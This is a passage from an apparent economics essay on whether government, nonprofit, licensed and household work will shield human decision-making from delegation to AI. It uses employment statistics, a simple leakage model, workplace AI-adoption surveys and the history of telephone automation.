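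The yardstick's most serious weakness is that it can overlook poor quality. An office that wrongly refuses a third of its claims may look very efficient, and its low cost then sets the payment for offices that read the files. A ministry that wanted to keep people in charge could prevent this by calculating the payment only from offices where caseworkers still decide. It has this option because it designs the yardstick, whereas a market price would fall regardless of what the ministry wanted.

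### The view that regulated sectors will stay human

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects very little competitive pressure to reach the sheltered sectors. In *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, he contrasts goods such as televisions and toys, whose prices have fallen, with health care, education and housing, whose prices have risen. He blames the increases on regulation and subsidy, and argues that incumbents in those sectors fear new technology and persuade the government to keep it out. As everything else gets cheaper, he expects these sectors to dominate the economy, so that most future jobs will be in them and "totally safe from AI, regardless of how good AI gets".

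He thinks this is terrible for consumers, who pay for it whenever they see a doctor or send a child to college. But if his account is right, regulated work is a very large and growing refuge.

Employment figures fit the predicted growth. Haver Analytics cites US government projections that health care and social assistance will provide most of the country's job growth over the next decade, and reports that about one in ten jobs across the mostly rich countries of the OECD is in health or social care. But cost disease predicts the same growth without any lobbying. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) notes that Americans spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computers, because cooks and waiters have become only a little more productive in decades. Restaurants open and close all the time, so their share of spending can't be due to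 a cartel that keeps out technology.

The budget argument is a bigger problem for Andreessen. Sheltered services went from 25% of spending to 40% when their relative cost doubled. Another doubling would take them to 57%, and a third doubling to 73%. Each step requires people to agree to pay more, and where the money comes from taxes, they can vote against it. Andreessen imagines a reader asking why people put up with this and answers, "I don't know, why do you?" People have put up with a lot of it so far, and the 1.5% in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario is far from a doubling, so a revolt may take decades. But the larger the share of spending that goes to sheltered services, the more a government would gain by weakening the rules that keep AI out.

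He also overlooks that protected incumbents can use AI themselves. A hospital may lobby against a cheap AI clinic while using the same software to read its own scans. Like the partners in the solicitor's firm, the hospital keeps the savings, and it keeps them for longer because regulation that shuts out cheaper rivals holds prices up.

A sector can keep its jobs and still hand its decisions to AI. AI Frontiers predicts that the cost of diagnosis will fall sharply while nurses, technicians and carers remain in demand, because patients will still need people to change their sheets and insert their drips. Spending would then move towards this hands-on care. A hospital could employ more people than ever while AI systems decided whom to admit, what to prescribe and when to discharge patients. Even if Andreessen were entirely right about employment there, the hospital would not be a refuge from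 the pressure to delegate to AI.

### Steady leakage and the need for a floor

How much does it matter if only a little pressure gets through? A small model, invented here as an illustration and fitted to no data, gives a rough idea. Let s be the share of all work that lies in sheltered sectors, and k the yearly rate at which competitive sectors delegate the work that people still do. Sheltered sectors delegate at the rate λk, where λ measures leakage: 0 means that no pressure gets through and 1 means that shelter makes no difference. After t years, people still do this share of the work:

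H(t) = (1 − s)e^(−kt) + s·e^(−λkt)

If k = 0.2, competitive sectors delegate about 18% of their remaining human work each year. With s = 0.3, the formula gives 0.7e^(−2) + 0.3e^(−2λ) after ten years. The last row of the table adds a floor that reserves half of all sheltered work for people.

| | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage (λ = 0) | 39% | 30% | 30% |
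| Some leakage (λ = 0.25) | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| Full leakage (λ = 1) | 14% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Some leakage (λ = 0.25) with a floor | 34% | 19% | 15% |

After ten years, a sector with some leakage still looks like a refuge. People do 28% of all work, twice as much as they would without any shelter, and most of it is in the sheltered sectors. Twenty years later they do only 7%, and the share is still falling. With λ at 0.25, delegation in the sheltered sectors takes four times as long as in the market, but it goes just as far. Only zero leakage or a floor changes the final level, and zero leakage is implausible for any office that hires from the same labour market as insurers and gets its money from a treasury.

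However, if leakage is slow enough, it may not matter much that sheltered sectors only delay delegation. If λ is 0.05, they take about 70 years to delegate half their work, and people who care mainly about the next few decades might not mind what happens after that.

The model leaves out a lot. It holds leakage constant, but yardstick payments would make leakage rise as more offices delegate. Leakage might also fall if offices delegate the easy files first and find that the rest are hard. The model also fixes the sheltered share s, although cost disease would move workers into these sectors. It doesn't allow for people inventing new work for humans or taking work back from an AI system after a scandal. It also weights all work equally, but a country where people do 15% of the work is in a very different position if that 15% consists of court judgments than if it consists of changing sheets.

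In the table, the floor also stays in place for thirty years. If wages keep up with growth, human casework costs more each year relative to AI, which gives the government a stronger reason to lower the floor. In Restrepo's economy, however, the remaining caseworkers' pay would be a shrinking share of national income, so a floor would become easier to afford the longer it lasted.

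## Official statistics: how large the sheltered sectors are

The leakage model assumed that sheltered sectors do 30% of all work. American statistics support estimates from about 5% to about 34% of paid jobs, depending on how strongly a job must be protected from competitive pressure to count as sheltered. These figures exclude unpaid work at home, which takes Americans about as many hours as paid work.

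### Government jobs and government money

Norway's government employs 30.1% of the country's workers. Sweden, Denmark and Finland are also above 25%, while Chile, Japan and Korea are below 10%. The OECD puts the average across its member countries at 18.4% in 2023. KDZ's *Public Employment in Europe* (2026) gives a European Union average of 18.8%, based on OECD data.

Taxes may still pay for many services in a country where the public sector's share of employment is low. Some countries employ most of their doctors and teachers directly, while others pay private or nonprofit organisations to employ them. Most Japanese hospitals, for example, are private but get most of their income from public insurance.

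The OECD average rose by only 0.3 percentage points between 2019 and 2023. If cost disease is moving workers into government, it is doing so slowly, though a four-year period that includes a pandemic is a poor test of this.

Government looks much larger when measured by spending. *Assessing government spending in OECD countries and searching for savings*, an OECD working paper, puts average government spending at around 40% of GDP. EU members of the OECD averaged 49.3% in 2024, with Finland and France above 57%. Spending per head in 2023, adjusted for local prices, ranged from $5,687 in Mexico to $65,697 in Luxembourg, but that gap also reflects how rich the two countries are.

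However, much of this money only passes through government. When a state pays a pension, the pensioner spends it in shops that compete with each other. A narrower measure, production costs, covers what governments spend on wages and on goods and services, but not pensions or benefits. In its latest edition, the OECD puts the average at 20.8% of GDP, compared with the 21.6% it reported for 2021.

Private contractors receive a large part of that. According to Our World in Data's *Spending on government outsourcing as share of GDP* (2025), the OECD counts as outsourcing what governments buy for their own use, such as accounting or IT services. It also counts what they pay market producers to provide to citizens, including medical treatment that public insurance reimburses.

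Earlier editions of the OECD's report put outsourcing at roughly 9 or 10% of GDP, and a rough check gives a similar size. Suppose that government employees earn the average wage and that all wages together come to half of GDP. Then 18.4% of workers cost 9.2% of GDP, which leaves at most

20.8 − 9.2 = 11.6%

for outsourcing. The services that governments provide with their own staff would therefore cost something like 9 to 12% of GDP, or about a quarter of what they spend.

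The distinction matters because a contractor has very little shelter. A company that answers the phones for a benefits office can lose the contract to a cheaper bidder, so its position is much like the insurer's. If the office replaces its caseworkers with a vendor's AI system, money moves from wages to outsourcing, and the government does less itself even if it spends as much as before.

### Market and non-market producers

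Whether a public hospital's staff appear in the 18.4% depends partly on how the hospital gets paid. Statistical offices follow common rules, called national accounts, which divide producers into market and non-market. A market producer sells at prices that affect how much it supplies and how much people buy, while a non-market producer gives its output away or charges too little to affect either much. Under the European version of the rules, a market producer's sales should cover at least half its costs over several years.

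Statisticians also ask who controls the producer. The OECD counts the staff of general government, which includes non-market producers that the government controls. It excludes the staff of market producers that the government controls, which are classed as public corporations even if the state owns every share.

A city hospital that costs £100 million a year to run is a market producer if it bills a public insurer £70 million for treatments, at the same rates that private hospitals get, and the city covers the remaining £30 million. If the city replaces the bills with a fixed grant, the hospital becomes non-market, and its several hundred nurses are counted as government workers even though their work stays the same. Money that covers a loss doesn't count as sales, so a state-owned firm with a soft enough budget constraint will also be classified as part of government.

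This division differs from the closure test, so the figures for general government include some organisations that have rivals and leave out some that have none. A free state school counts as non-market, but it can lose pupils, and the funding attached to them, to a nearby school. A state water company that covers its costs from bills counts as a market producer, even though its customers can't switch to another supplier.

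Non-market output has no meaningful price, so statisticians value it at what it cost to produce. *Government production and consumption; transactions, sectors*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, therefore shows a net operating surplus of exactly zero for local governments in 2025. This convention could make a government that delegated heavily to AI appear to have shrunk. If a benefits office replaced two hundred caseworkers with a system that cost a tenth as much, the recorded value of its work would fall, even though it decided just as many claims.

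### Nonprofits and licence holders

American nonprofits had 12.8 million jobs in 2022, or 9.9% of private-sector jobs. Two-thirds of the nonprofit jobs were in health care and social assistance. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit Sector Research Data*, which covers only the main tax category for charities. The bureau does not plan another update until 2029, so official statistics will be slow to show if charities start replacing staff with AI.

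A household survey produces a lower number. *For-Profit, Nonprofit, and Government Sector Jobs in 2022* (Gallagher, 2023) reports that 6.5% of employed Americans, or about 10.3 million people, worked for nonprofits. The payroll records behind the higher figure count jobs, so someone with two jobs can appear twice, whereas the survey counts each person once, by main job. Some respondents may also not know that the hospital they work for is a nonprofit.

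Nonprofits serving households produced $1.3 trillion in value added in 2024, after depreciation, according to FRED's *Net value added* (2025). That is roughly 5% of the American economy, also measured after depreciation.

In Britain, the National Council for Voluntary Organisations puts the paid staff of charities and similar bodies at only about 3% of the workforce. One reason the share is so small is that British hospitals mostly belong to the government, so nurses who would count as nonprofit workers in Boston count as government workers there.

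Licences cover many more people. In the American statistics, a licence is a government agency's legal permission to work in an occupation. In 2025, 21.6% of employed people held one. Koumenta and Pagliero used a survey designed for the purpose to estimate in 2019 that licensing affects about 22% of workers in the European Union.

Many licence holders work outside the traditional professions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation* reports that 71.3% of health practitioners and 59.8% of people in legal occupations hold a licence. But legal occupations are small, with about 1.1 million licence holders, compared with about 1.9 million in transport and material moving.

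The table counts everyone who holds a licence, including people who don't need it for their present job. A nurse who now sells medical equipment may keep her licence, but it won't protect her if an AI system can do the selling. The share of jobs that require a licence is therefore lower than 21.6%.

### Unpaid work at home

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities in 2025, 0.69 on shopping and obtaining services, 0.49 on caring for people in their own household and 0.15 on helping people outside it. The total, 3.32 hours, equals the time they spent on paid work and related activities, including commuting. These averages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* and include all seven days of the week and people without jobs.

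The coincidence is less exact than it looks, because the shopping figure includes time spent at the doctor's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) also has a modest sample of about 6,100 interviews, and a government shutdown left it without diaries for six weeks of the autumn. Even so, the estimates would have to be far off for the true amount of unpaid work to be small.

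Putting a price on this work is harder. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, treats each household as a firm that sells its services back to itself. He multiplies the hours by a market wage and adds the value of using cars and appliances. By this measure, household production made up 16% of GDP in 2024 and 30% of consumption, with both totals extended to include it. The share of consumption is higher because households produce only things that people consume, whereas GDP also includes investment and government services.

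The British statistics office, ONS, arrives at a much higher number. It valued unpaid household services in 2023 at £1.7 trillion, equal to 61% of GDP. Expressed in the American way, that is

0.61 / 1.61 = 38%

of the extended total, more than twice Bridgman's figure. Britons don't do twice as much housework. The difference probably comes mostly from method, because the British account often prices the service instead of the hours. It uses childminders' hourly prices for childcare and draws on taxi prices for transport. It also treats parents as responsible for children whenever they aren't in school or formal care, while the American account relies on diaries of people's main activities. Parents who cook while a child plays in the next room are only cooking in the American figures.

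Both accounts count only tasks that a household could pay an outsider to do, so they are a fairly good measure of what families could delegate in principle. Most of this work is physical. Food preparation and cleanup take 43 minutes a day, while household management, such as paying bills and planning, takes about ten. For now, the lack of cheap household robots protects much of this work from AI at least as well as the fact that it isn't sold.

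### Counting each worker once

It is tempting to add the groups of paid workers together. For the United States in 2022, government employed 13.4% of workers and nonprofits 6.5%, while 21.7% of workers held a licence:

13.4 + 6.5 + 21.7 = 41.6%

Adding the number of government employees to the number of licence holders counts licensed public school teachers twice. The error is sizeable because teachers make up about a third of government workers who hold a licence or certification.

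The overlap with government is easy to remove. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by industry* shows that 37.4% of government workers held a licence in 2022. Since government employed 13.4% of all workers, the overlap is

0.374 × 13.4 = 5.0 points

For nonprofits, we can only put limits on the overlap. Gallagher reports that 34.6% of their workers held a licence or a certification. A certification comes from a private body and gives no legal right to work. The overlap is therefore between zero, if none of these workers held a licence, and 0.346 × 6.5 = 2.2 points, if all of them did. The true figure must be close to 2.2, because only 2.4% of workers across private industry hold a certification without a licence.

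Government and nonprofits don't overlap with each other, since the survey assigns each person to one type of employer. So the share of workers in at least one of the three groups is

41.6 − 5.0 − 2.2 = 34.4%

or up to 36.6% if hardly any nonprofit workers are licensed. Both sources use the same household survey, so differences in definition shouldn't disturb the result much.

More recent data would probably not change it either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 21.8 million government workers for 2024, of whom 36.8% held a licence. With workers in both groups counted once, government workers and licence holders made up 30.1% of all workers, the same share as in 2022.

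### Grading the shields

The 34.4% includes both tax inspectors and licensed estate agents, although an estate agent can quickly lose every client to a rival. The table sorts the same people by how well their organisations are protected from closure.

| Shield | Who has it | Share of employed Americans, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No sale at all | People doing unpaid work at home | Not in the count |
| Tax funding, mostly without rivals | Public administration | 4.8% |
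| Tax funding, with rivals | Government schools, universities and hospitals | 6.5% |
| Varies | Other government work, such as the post and public transport | 2.1% |
| A licence, but clients can leave | Licence holders outside government and nonprofits | 14.5% |
| A limit on taking profits, often with income from fees | Nonprofits | 6.5% |

The split within government uses Gallagher's figures, in which 36.2% of government workers are in public administration and 48.3% in education and health. The licensed group excludes licence holders who work for governments or nonprofits.

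The grades are rough because some public schools have no rival within fifty miles, and a few nonprofits have endowments large enough to protect them from any competitor. The employment figures don't separate charities funded by gifts from those that charge for every service. Two-thirds of nonprofit jobs are in health care and social assistance, where patients or their insurers often pay, so it seems safer to assume that most nonprofit workers depend heavily on fees.

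A narrow estimate includes only public administration, at 4.8%. It assumes that an organisation is sheltered only if taxes fund it and nobody can take their business elsewhere. The survey leaves out soldiers on active duty, who would add just under one percentage point. However, the military faces more dangerous competitors than any other part of the state.

The wide estimate of 34% assumes that any one of these protections is enough. Almost half the difference between the two estimates comes from treating a licence as shelter even where its holder competes for clients. It is hard to argue that a licence protects such a holder from closure. Counting it as shelter makes more sense if the licence itself reserves decisions for people, as some do by requiring a doctor or engineer to sign.

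There is no need to subtract government contractors from either estimate, because their staff already appear among the employees of private businesses.

Whether unpaid work counts makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that sheltered workers put in the same hours as everyone else and produce as much. Then the American figures, which come from different years between 2022 and 2025, give approximately:

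| | Narrow estimate | Wide estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paid jobs | 5% | 34% |
| Share of paid and unpaid hours | 52% | 67% |
| Share of paid and unpaid output | 20% | 45% |

The leakage model's sheltered share of 30% is close to the wide estimate for paid jobs. If the narrow estimate is right, a floor that reserved half of sheltered work for people would eventually leave them with about 2.5% of paid work instead of 15%. Anyone who cites the size of the sheltered sectors against the disempowerment argument therefore needs to argue that the weaker shields will hold as well as the strong ones.

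These percentages don't measure influence. Public administration employs about one in twenty American workers, but its staff collect taxes, run the courts and decide who gets a licence. Federal judges with life tenure can block a president's order, but there are fewer than a thousand of them, too few to change any of the rounded figures above. Cooking at home takes up a great deal of people's time but gives them almost no influence over government.

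But the number of people employed matters too, not only who makes the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states treat people well partly because they need so many of them. As long as American government needs 8 million people in public administration, it has to keep most of them willing to come to work. If it needed only ten thousand, those officials might still make every important decision, but the rest of the 8 million could no longer put pressure on the government by refusing to work.

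## Workplace surveys: whether sheltered employers use AI less

American public employees are about as likely as private-sector employees to use AI at work. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 43% of public employees and 41% of private-sector employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. The private sector led only in the share of employees who used it at least a few times a week, which was 25%, compared with 21% in the public sector.

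Public-sector use had been 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% a year later. Frequent use rose from 10% to 21% over the whole period, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Agencies did this with almost no specialist hiring, since fewer than 0.3% of public-sector job adverts were for AI-related work. Makridis suggests that chatbots are so cheap and easy to use that an analyst can start without help from the IT department.

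Public employers appear slower than private ones to plan for AI. Only 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% of private employees. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that just 26% of all employees knew of a clear plan in August 2026. Both sector figures are higher than that, so they must either leave out some workers or count weaker agreement than Gallup usually does. The 16-point gap between the sectors is probably more reliable than either figure.

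The figures for AI use are similarly puzzling. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) puts use among all employees at 46% in the same quarter, higher than in either sector. Nonprofit workers are too few to raise the overall figure that much, since practically all of them would have to use AI. Gallup presumably calculated the sector figures on a different base, and a two-point difference between the sectors means very little.

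Frequent use was still rising in both sectors in a later wave of Gallup's panel. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 it reached about 29% in the private sector and the mid-20s among both federal and state or local employees. The private sector had been at 25% one quarter earlier, so government was only a few months behind on this measure.

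State and local government also had an unusually large share of occasional users, more than a quarter of employees in most recent waves. Across the whole panel, 28% of occasional users had become frequent users by the next wave they took part in, while 17.5% had stopped using AI. If state and local employees follow the same pattern, their frequent use will keep growing even if nobody else tries AI.

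### Different jobs in different sectors

Makridis notes that white-collar work is less concentrated in the private sector, which makes the public sector's AI use look higher by comparison than it should. If 70% of people with desk jobs and 22% of everyone else used AI in both sectors, the public sector would show higher overall use because a larger share of its workers have desk jobs. These rates are invented, but Gallup found a divide of this kind in August 2025, when use ranged from 57% to 76% in professional services, finance and technology, and from 33% to 38% in retail, health care and manufacturing.

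If 40% of private-sector workers have desk jobs, these rates give a private-sector average of

0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 22 = 41%

If 60% of public-sector workers have desk jobs, the same rates give

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 22 = 51%

An observed 43% would then hide an eight-point lag. If only desk workers were behind, 57% of those in the public sector would be using AI, compared with 70% in the private sector.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of desk jobs. If 44% of public-sector workers had desk jobs, the expected figure would also be 43% and there would be no lag. Even an eight-point lag amounts to less than a year's delay at the current pace, since use among all American employees rose from 46% in late 2025 to 53% in August 2026.

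AI use also varies widely within the public sector. Gallup found that 63% of people working in colleges and universities and 56% of those in schools used AI in late 2025, but only about 41 to 43% of those in government or public policy did. The amount of writing and preparation in a teacher's job seems a more likely explanation than competition. Schools face competition that tax offices don't, but American hospitals compete too, and health care was in the same low range as government.

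### Employees ahead of their employers

A larger difference appears in a survey that covered both public employees' own use of AI and their employers' use. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI.

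| | Has used generative AI at work | Says the employer has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| EU countries | 65% | 19% |
| Britain | 55% | 36% |

The gap is widest in EU education, where 86% of respondents used some kind of AI and 22% said their organisation had adopted it. The theory of slack predicts this pattern of eager workers and slow employers. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes a high-school art teacher in California who began using ChatGPT to improve her messages to parents, then switched to Google's Gemini when her school district made it an official tool.

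However, some of the gap may arise because employees don't know that their employer uses AI. Kemp (2026) reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that one in five American employees don't know whether their organisation has integrated AI. A nurse, for example, could easily be unaware that her hospital uses it to schedule operating theatres.

About 80% of generative AI users in the survey said it made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what their employers expected of them. Higher expectations would be one sign that competitive pressure is reaching public offices. Outside South Africa, fewer than 20% of users reported them, possibly because managers who haven't deployed AI don't know how much time their staff are saving. In South Africa, where employers had adopted AI most often, more than half did. But the South African respondents were also much younger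 and more often worked in technology, so employer adoption may not be the reason.

Over half of the respondents said there was too little guidance, and only 8% of those in Britain had heard of the British government's framework for generative AI, published a year earlier. The framework was written mainly for central government, where about a fifth of the respondents in Britain worked. Still, it could not have stopped staff who had never heard of it from delegating work to AI.

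### Who answers the surveys

Esnaashari and colleagues recruited their respondents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The questionnaire took about seven minutes and paid about £1.20. It was in English everywhere, including France, where 59 people answered. The team didn't weight the results to match the workforce, and they warn that people on Prolific may be more engaged with technology than their colleagues.

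The American results suggest the warning is justified. In March 2025, 70% of the Turing survey's American respondents had used generative AI at work, yet nine months later only 43% of public employees in Gallup's random sample used any kind of AI. The Turing survey also counts people who tried AI and stopped, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap, particularly when use was growing quickly.

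Another problem with paid online panels is that AI may have filled in some of the questionnaires. Makridis cites Westwood (2025), who showed that AI systems posing as respondents can get past the usual attention and quality checks almost every time.

Surveys of people starting training courses are skewed in the opposite direction, since people sign up for an introductory course partly because they don't know the subject. InnovateUS, an American nonprofit, has trained more than 250,000 public employees in AI and related skills. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes 106,300 responses that the nonprofit collected from people about to start a course between June 2024 and May 2026. Of these, 51% had never used generative AI and another 14% had tried it only outside work, which leaves about 35% who had used it on the job. These figures average two years of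 rapid growth in AI use, so they look out of date. In a pilot course for New York State employees, 41% had never used generative AI, according to Government Technology.

In three samples of American public employees, roughly 35%, 43% and 70% used AI. Gallup's 43% deserves the most weight, because Gallup recruits its panel at random and adjusts the results to match the population.

The InnovateUS data are more useful for explaining why people don't use AI. Among non-users, 28% said it didn't apply to their role, 23% didn't know how to use it, and 19% weren't sure they were allowed to. A course can teach people how to use AI, and an email from the head of the agency can tell them whether they're allowed to, so neither of those barriers would give people a lasting share of the decisions.

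### Nonprofits and licensed professions

In 2023, about 7% of nonprofit workers used AI frequently, the lowest share in any sector that Gallup measured. By the second quarter of 2025, they had caught up with private-sector workers, at about 21%, and in early 2026 they were slightly behind. Their catching up is surprising because most nonprofit jobs are in health care and social assistance, where use is moderate. If the limits on taking profits from charities slow the use of AI, the effect is too small to show in these figures. The limits could still slow the replacement of staff, which Gallup's question about use doesn't cover.

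Licensing doesn't seem to prevent AI use either. Makridis places legal occupations in a group where roughly 28 to 35% of people used AI frequently in the first quarter of 2026 and about as many used it occasionally. Among all employees, 27% used it frequently. Frequent use was near 30% in education, where many jobs require a licence, and in the high 20s in health care. It was rising in all three fields.

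Lawyers do use AI less than people in business and finance, 44% of whom use it frequently. Professional rules might be holding them back, since a lawyer can lose her licence for filing an invented citation, while an analyst who makes a bad forecast usually risks only embarrassment. But the work also differs. Gallup's legal category also includes paralegals, and its health care category includes receptionists and hospital porters, so neither figure covers only the people whom licensing rules make responsible for decisions.

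### People who do the same work

The best way to avoid the composition problem is to compare people who do the same task. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, run in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey identified each worker's occupation and listed up to ten of its most important tasks. Workers ticked the tasks they performed, then the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

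Bick and colleagues call workers' use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". In about four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. But no more than 70% of the people who do any given task used AI for it, and for most tasks the share was below half.

These differences among people doing the same work are much larger than the four-point gap in frequent use between public and private employees. They also suggest that competition has not yet made AI use compulsory, even in markets. If an insurer can still survive while half its adjusters ignore AI, a benefits office and an insurer may use AI at similar rates simply because neither is under much pressure to use it. Similar rates in 2026 would then be a poor guide to what happens once refusing to use AI costs the insurer a lot of money.

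Workers use generative AI less for some tasks than the content of those tasks would suggest. Several research teams have scored tasks by how much generative AI could help with them, and clerical and administrative work tends to score highly, but use in that work is modest. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills, compliance rules or data privacy may limit use among these workers, and that liability may limit it in work that involves care or safety. Jobs with low scores but high use tend to give people a lot of autonomy.

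A benefits office does a lot of clerical work with private medical records, so it faces several of these possible obstacles to using AI at once. How long they would last depends on which one matters. Bick and colleagues find that people who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, as we would expect if people only have to learn to use it once. A lack of skill should therefore fade with practice, but liability should remain, since a nurse who has used AI for five years is still responsible for a wrong dose. However, Bick and colleagues mention liability and compliance only as possible explanations, and the low use in clerical work is consistent with any of these obstacles.

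### Surveys of businesses

The US Census Bureau surveys employers instead of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses its survey for November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% with the same weighting. In the private sector too, then, some employees use AI at work before their employers adopt it, while some firms adopt AI without any worker using it for tasks.

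The survey covers businesses, so it leaves out government agencies and families. The published results have no category for nonprofits, so they can't be used to compare a charity hospital with a commercial one. The survey therefore mainly describes employers that face competition and provides very little information about sheltered ones.

Survey estimates of AI adoption depend on what is asked and who answers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms had adopted AI. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for work. In a survey of business executives, 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. Much of the spread arises because most firms are tiny, while large firms employ most people and adopt AI more often. Executives may also feel that they ought to report using AI.

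The wording of a survey question also affects how much AI use people report. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, and reported use among professional services firms rose by 10.6 points. A difference of two or four points between the public and private sectors could easily arise because one group of workers interprets "use" a little more broadly than the other.

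### What the surveys miss about delegation

Most of the reported use looks more like help with paperwork than delegation of decisions. In the Turing survey, over 70% of generative AI users used it to write emails, and more than half used it to edit documents or prepare reports. Direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. People who had stopped making judgements at work would probably notice that their jobs had become easier, though they might not admit it in a survey.

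Still, people who give the same survey answer can use AI very differently. The Californian art teacher rereads what the chatbot has written and edits it if the tone is wrong. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court and never noticed that it played down signs of danger. A survey would record both as using AI for writing, but the child protection worker had let the system shape a court's view of how safe a child was.

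The Turing survey's question about "decision-support AI" relates more closely to decisions. Between 25 and 32% of respondents in Britain, the EU and the United States had used it, compared with 62% in South Africa. But the paper's definition is medical, with examples such as identifying conditions or predicting risk, so it's hard to know what a planning officer or teacher who answered yes had in mind. The answers also don't show whether people follow the system's advice.

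Employees don't always use the AI systems their employers provide. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the American federal government, gave its staff a chatbot. GSA reports that, according to usage logs, about 65% of staff never used it during the study period. In an accompanying survey, the most common complaint was that the chatbot didn't fit into existing workflows.

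The Census survey has better information about replacement. Two-thirds of the firms that use AI say they use it only to assist with tasks, and 2% of firms report that AI has reduced employment. Reductions are more common among firms that use AI in many business functions and invest in it. Once the analysis accounts for these factors, workers' own use of AI has no significant link to job cuts. This suggests that delegation may depend more on strategies and deployments, where government seems to lag, than on individual use, where it has nearly caught up. But the evidence comes entirely from businesses, and a correlation can't show that deploying AI caused the cuts.

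Surveys of employees would also miss the most complete form of delegation. Suppose 43% of the benefits office's 200 caseworkers, or 86 people, use a chatbot. The office then buys the AI caseworker, lets it decide every claim, and keeps ten people to answer letters from claimants. None of the ten uses AI. The next survey would show AI use falling from 43% to zero, because the caseworkers the system replaced would no longer work there.

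## Studies of earlier technologies under different ownership and competition

Public and private employees now use AI at similar rates, but their employers have had only a few years to respond to it. Economists have followed some older technologies for much longer, and in a few cases they could compare organisations that faced competition with similar ones that didn't. Such comparisons give better evidence of cause and effect than surveys do.

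### Telephone operators in a monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T provided most American telephone service through regional companies known as the Bell System. At first, operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to connect calls automatically. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978.

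AT&T was slow to replace telephone operators with machines, and a legal settlement in 1913 left it with what amounted to a regulated monopoly. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the first thirty years of the delay largely to immature machines and a business organised around operators, and the next sixty to the economics of small towns, rather than to shelter from competition.

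Operators also timed calls, wrote out billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Bell didn't reply when Strowger offered to sell it his system, because its managers thought no machine could match an operator's flexibility. AT&T's own trials in the early 1900s found no real savings. Dialling eventually required new handsets, directories and accounting, as well as regulators' approval for new prices. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which a numbered dial couldn't handle until AT&T printed letters beside the numbers.

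Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a small model, in which every activity of the firm depends on one shared task, such as connecting calls. Mechanising that task lowers the cost of each activity by α/2, but the firm loses a benefit β wherever a mechanised task has to fit together with a manual one. Mechanising the shared task alone can therefore pay only if

α/2 > β

If a firm can't mechanise tasks separately, it has to mechanise all of them or none, and mechanising all of them takes a much larger investment. A benefits office could face the same problem. An AI caseworker that decides claims in seconds saves little if the medical evidence still arrives on paper and the appeals officer has to ask someone why a claim failed.

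The spread of automatic switching over the sixty years after 1919 had more to do with how quickly possible connections multiply as subscribers are added. Q subscribers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections between them. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million and a city with 45,000 has about a billion, so the city has 45 times as many subscribers but about 2,000 times as many possible connections. Manual switching became unmanageable in cities while it still worked well in villages. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest.

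Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate how much of the delay came from weak competition, and they consider the question hard to settle without a competitive telephone industry to compare with. They suspect that more competition would not have shortened the delay. Regulators let AT&T earn a return on its capital, which rewarded it for buying expensive equipment, and rivals would have left each company with fewer customers to pay for a switch. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in Britain and Australia, and they took about as long to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia also started in 1912 and finished in 1991.

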